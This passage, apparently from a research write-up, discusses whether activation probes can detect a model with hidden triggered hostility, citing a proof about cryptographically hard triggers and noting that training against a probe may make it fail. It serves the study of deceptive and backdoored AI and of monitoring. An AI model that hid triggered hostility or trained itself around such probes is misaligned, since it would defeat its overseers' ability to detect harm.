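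Haralambiev also offers a proof that no efficient probe can detect such a model if the questions that trigger its hostility follow a rule as hard to predict as a cryptographic function. But a model that acts on the rule has to compute it, so a probe may be able to read the result from the model's activations even if it could never predict that result from the questions alone.

The experiment used two small models and an artificial task, and the Fanatic was not trained to evade the probe. Training a model against a probe may be enough to make the probe fail on that model. But if a model sincerely believes that its harmful conduct is right, reading a different layer may not help, because there may be no contrary belief in any layer. A probe that detects no lie in such a model is reading it faithfully, and finding the harm requires testing what the model does or values.
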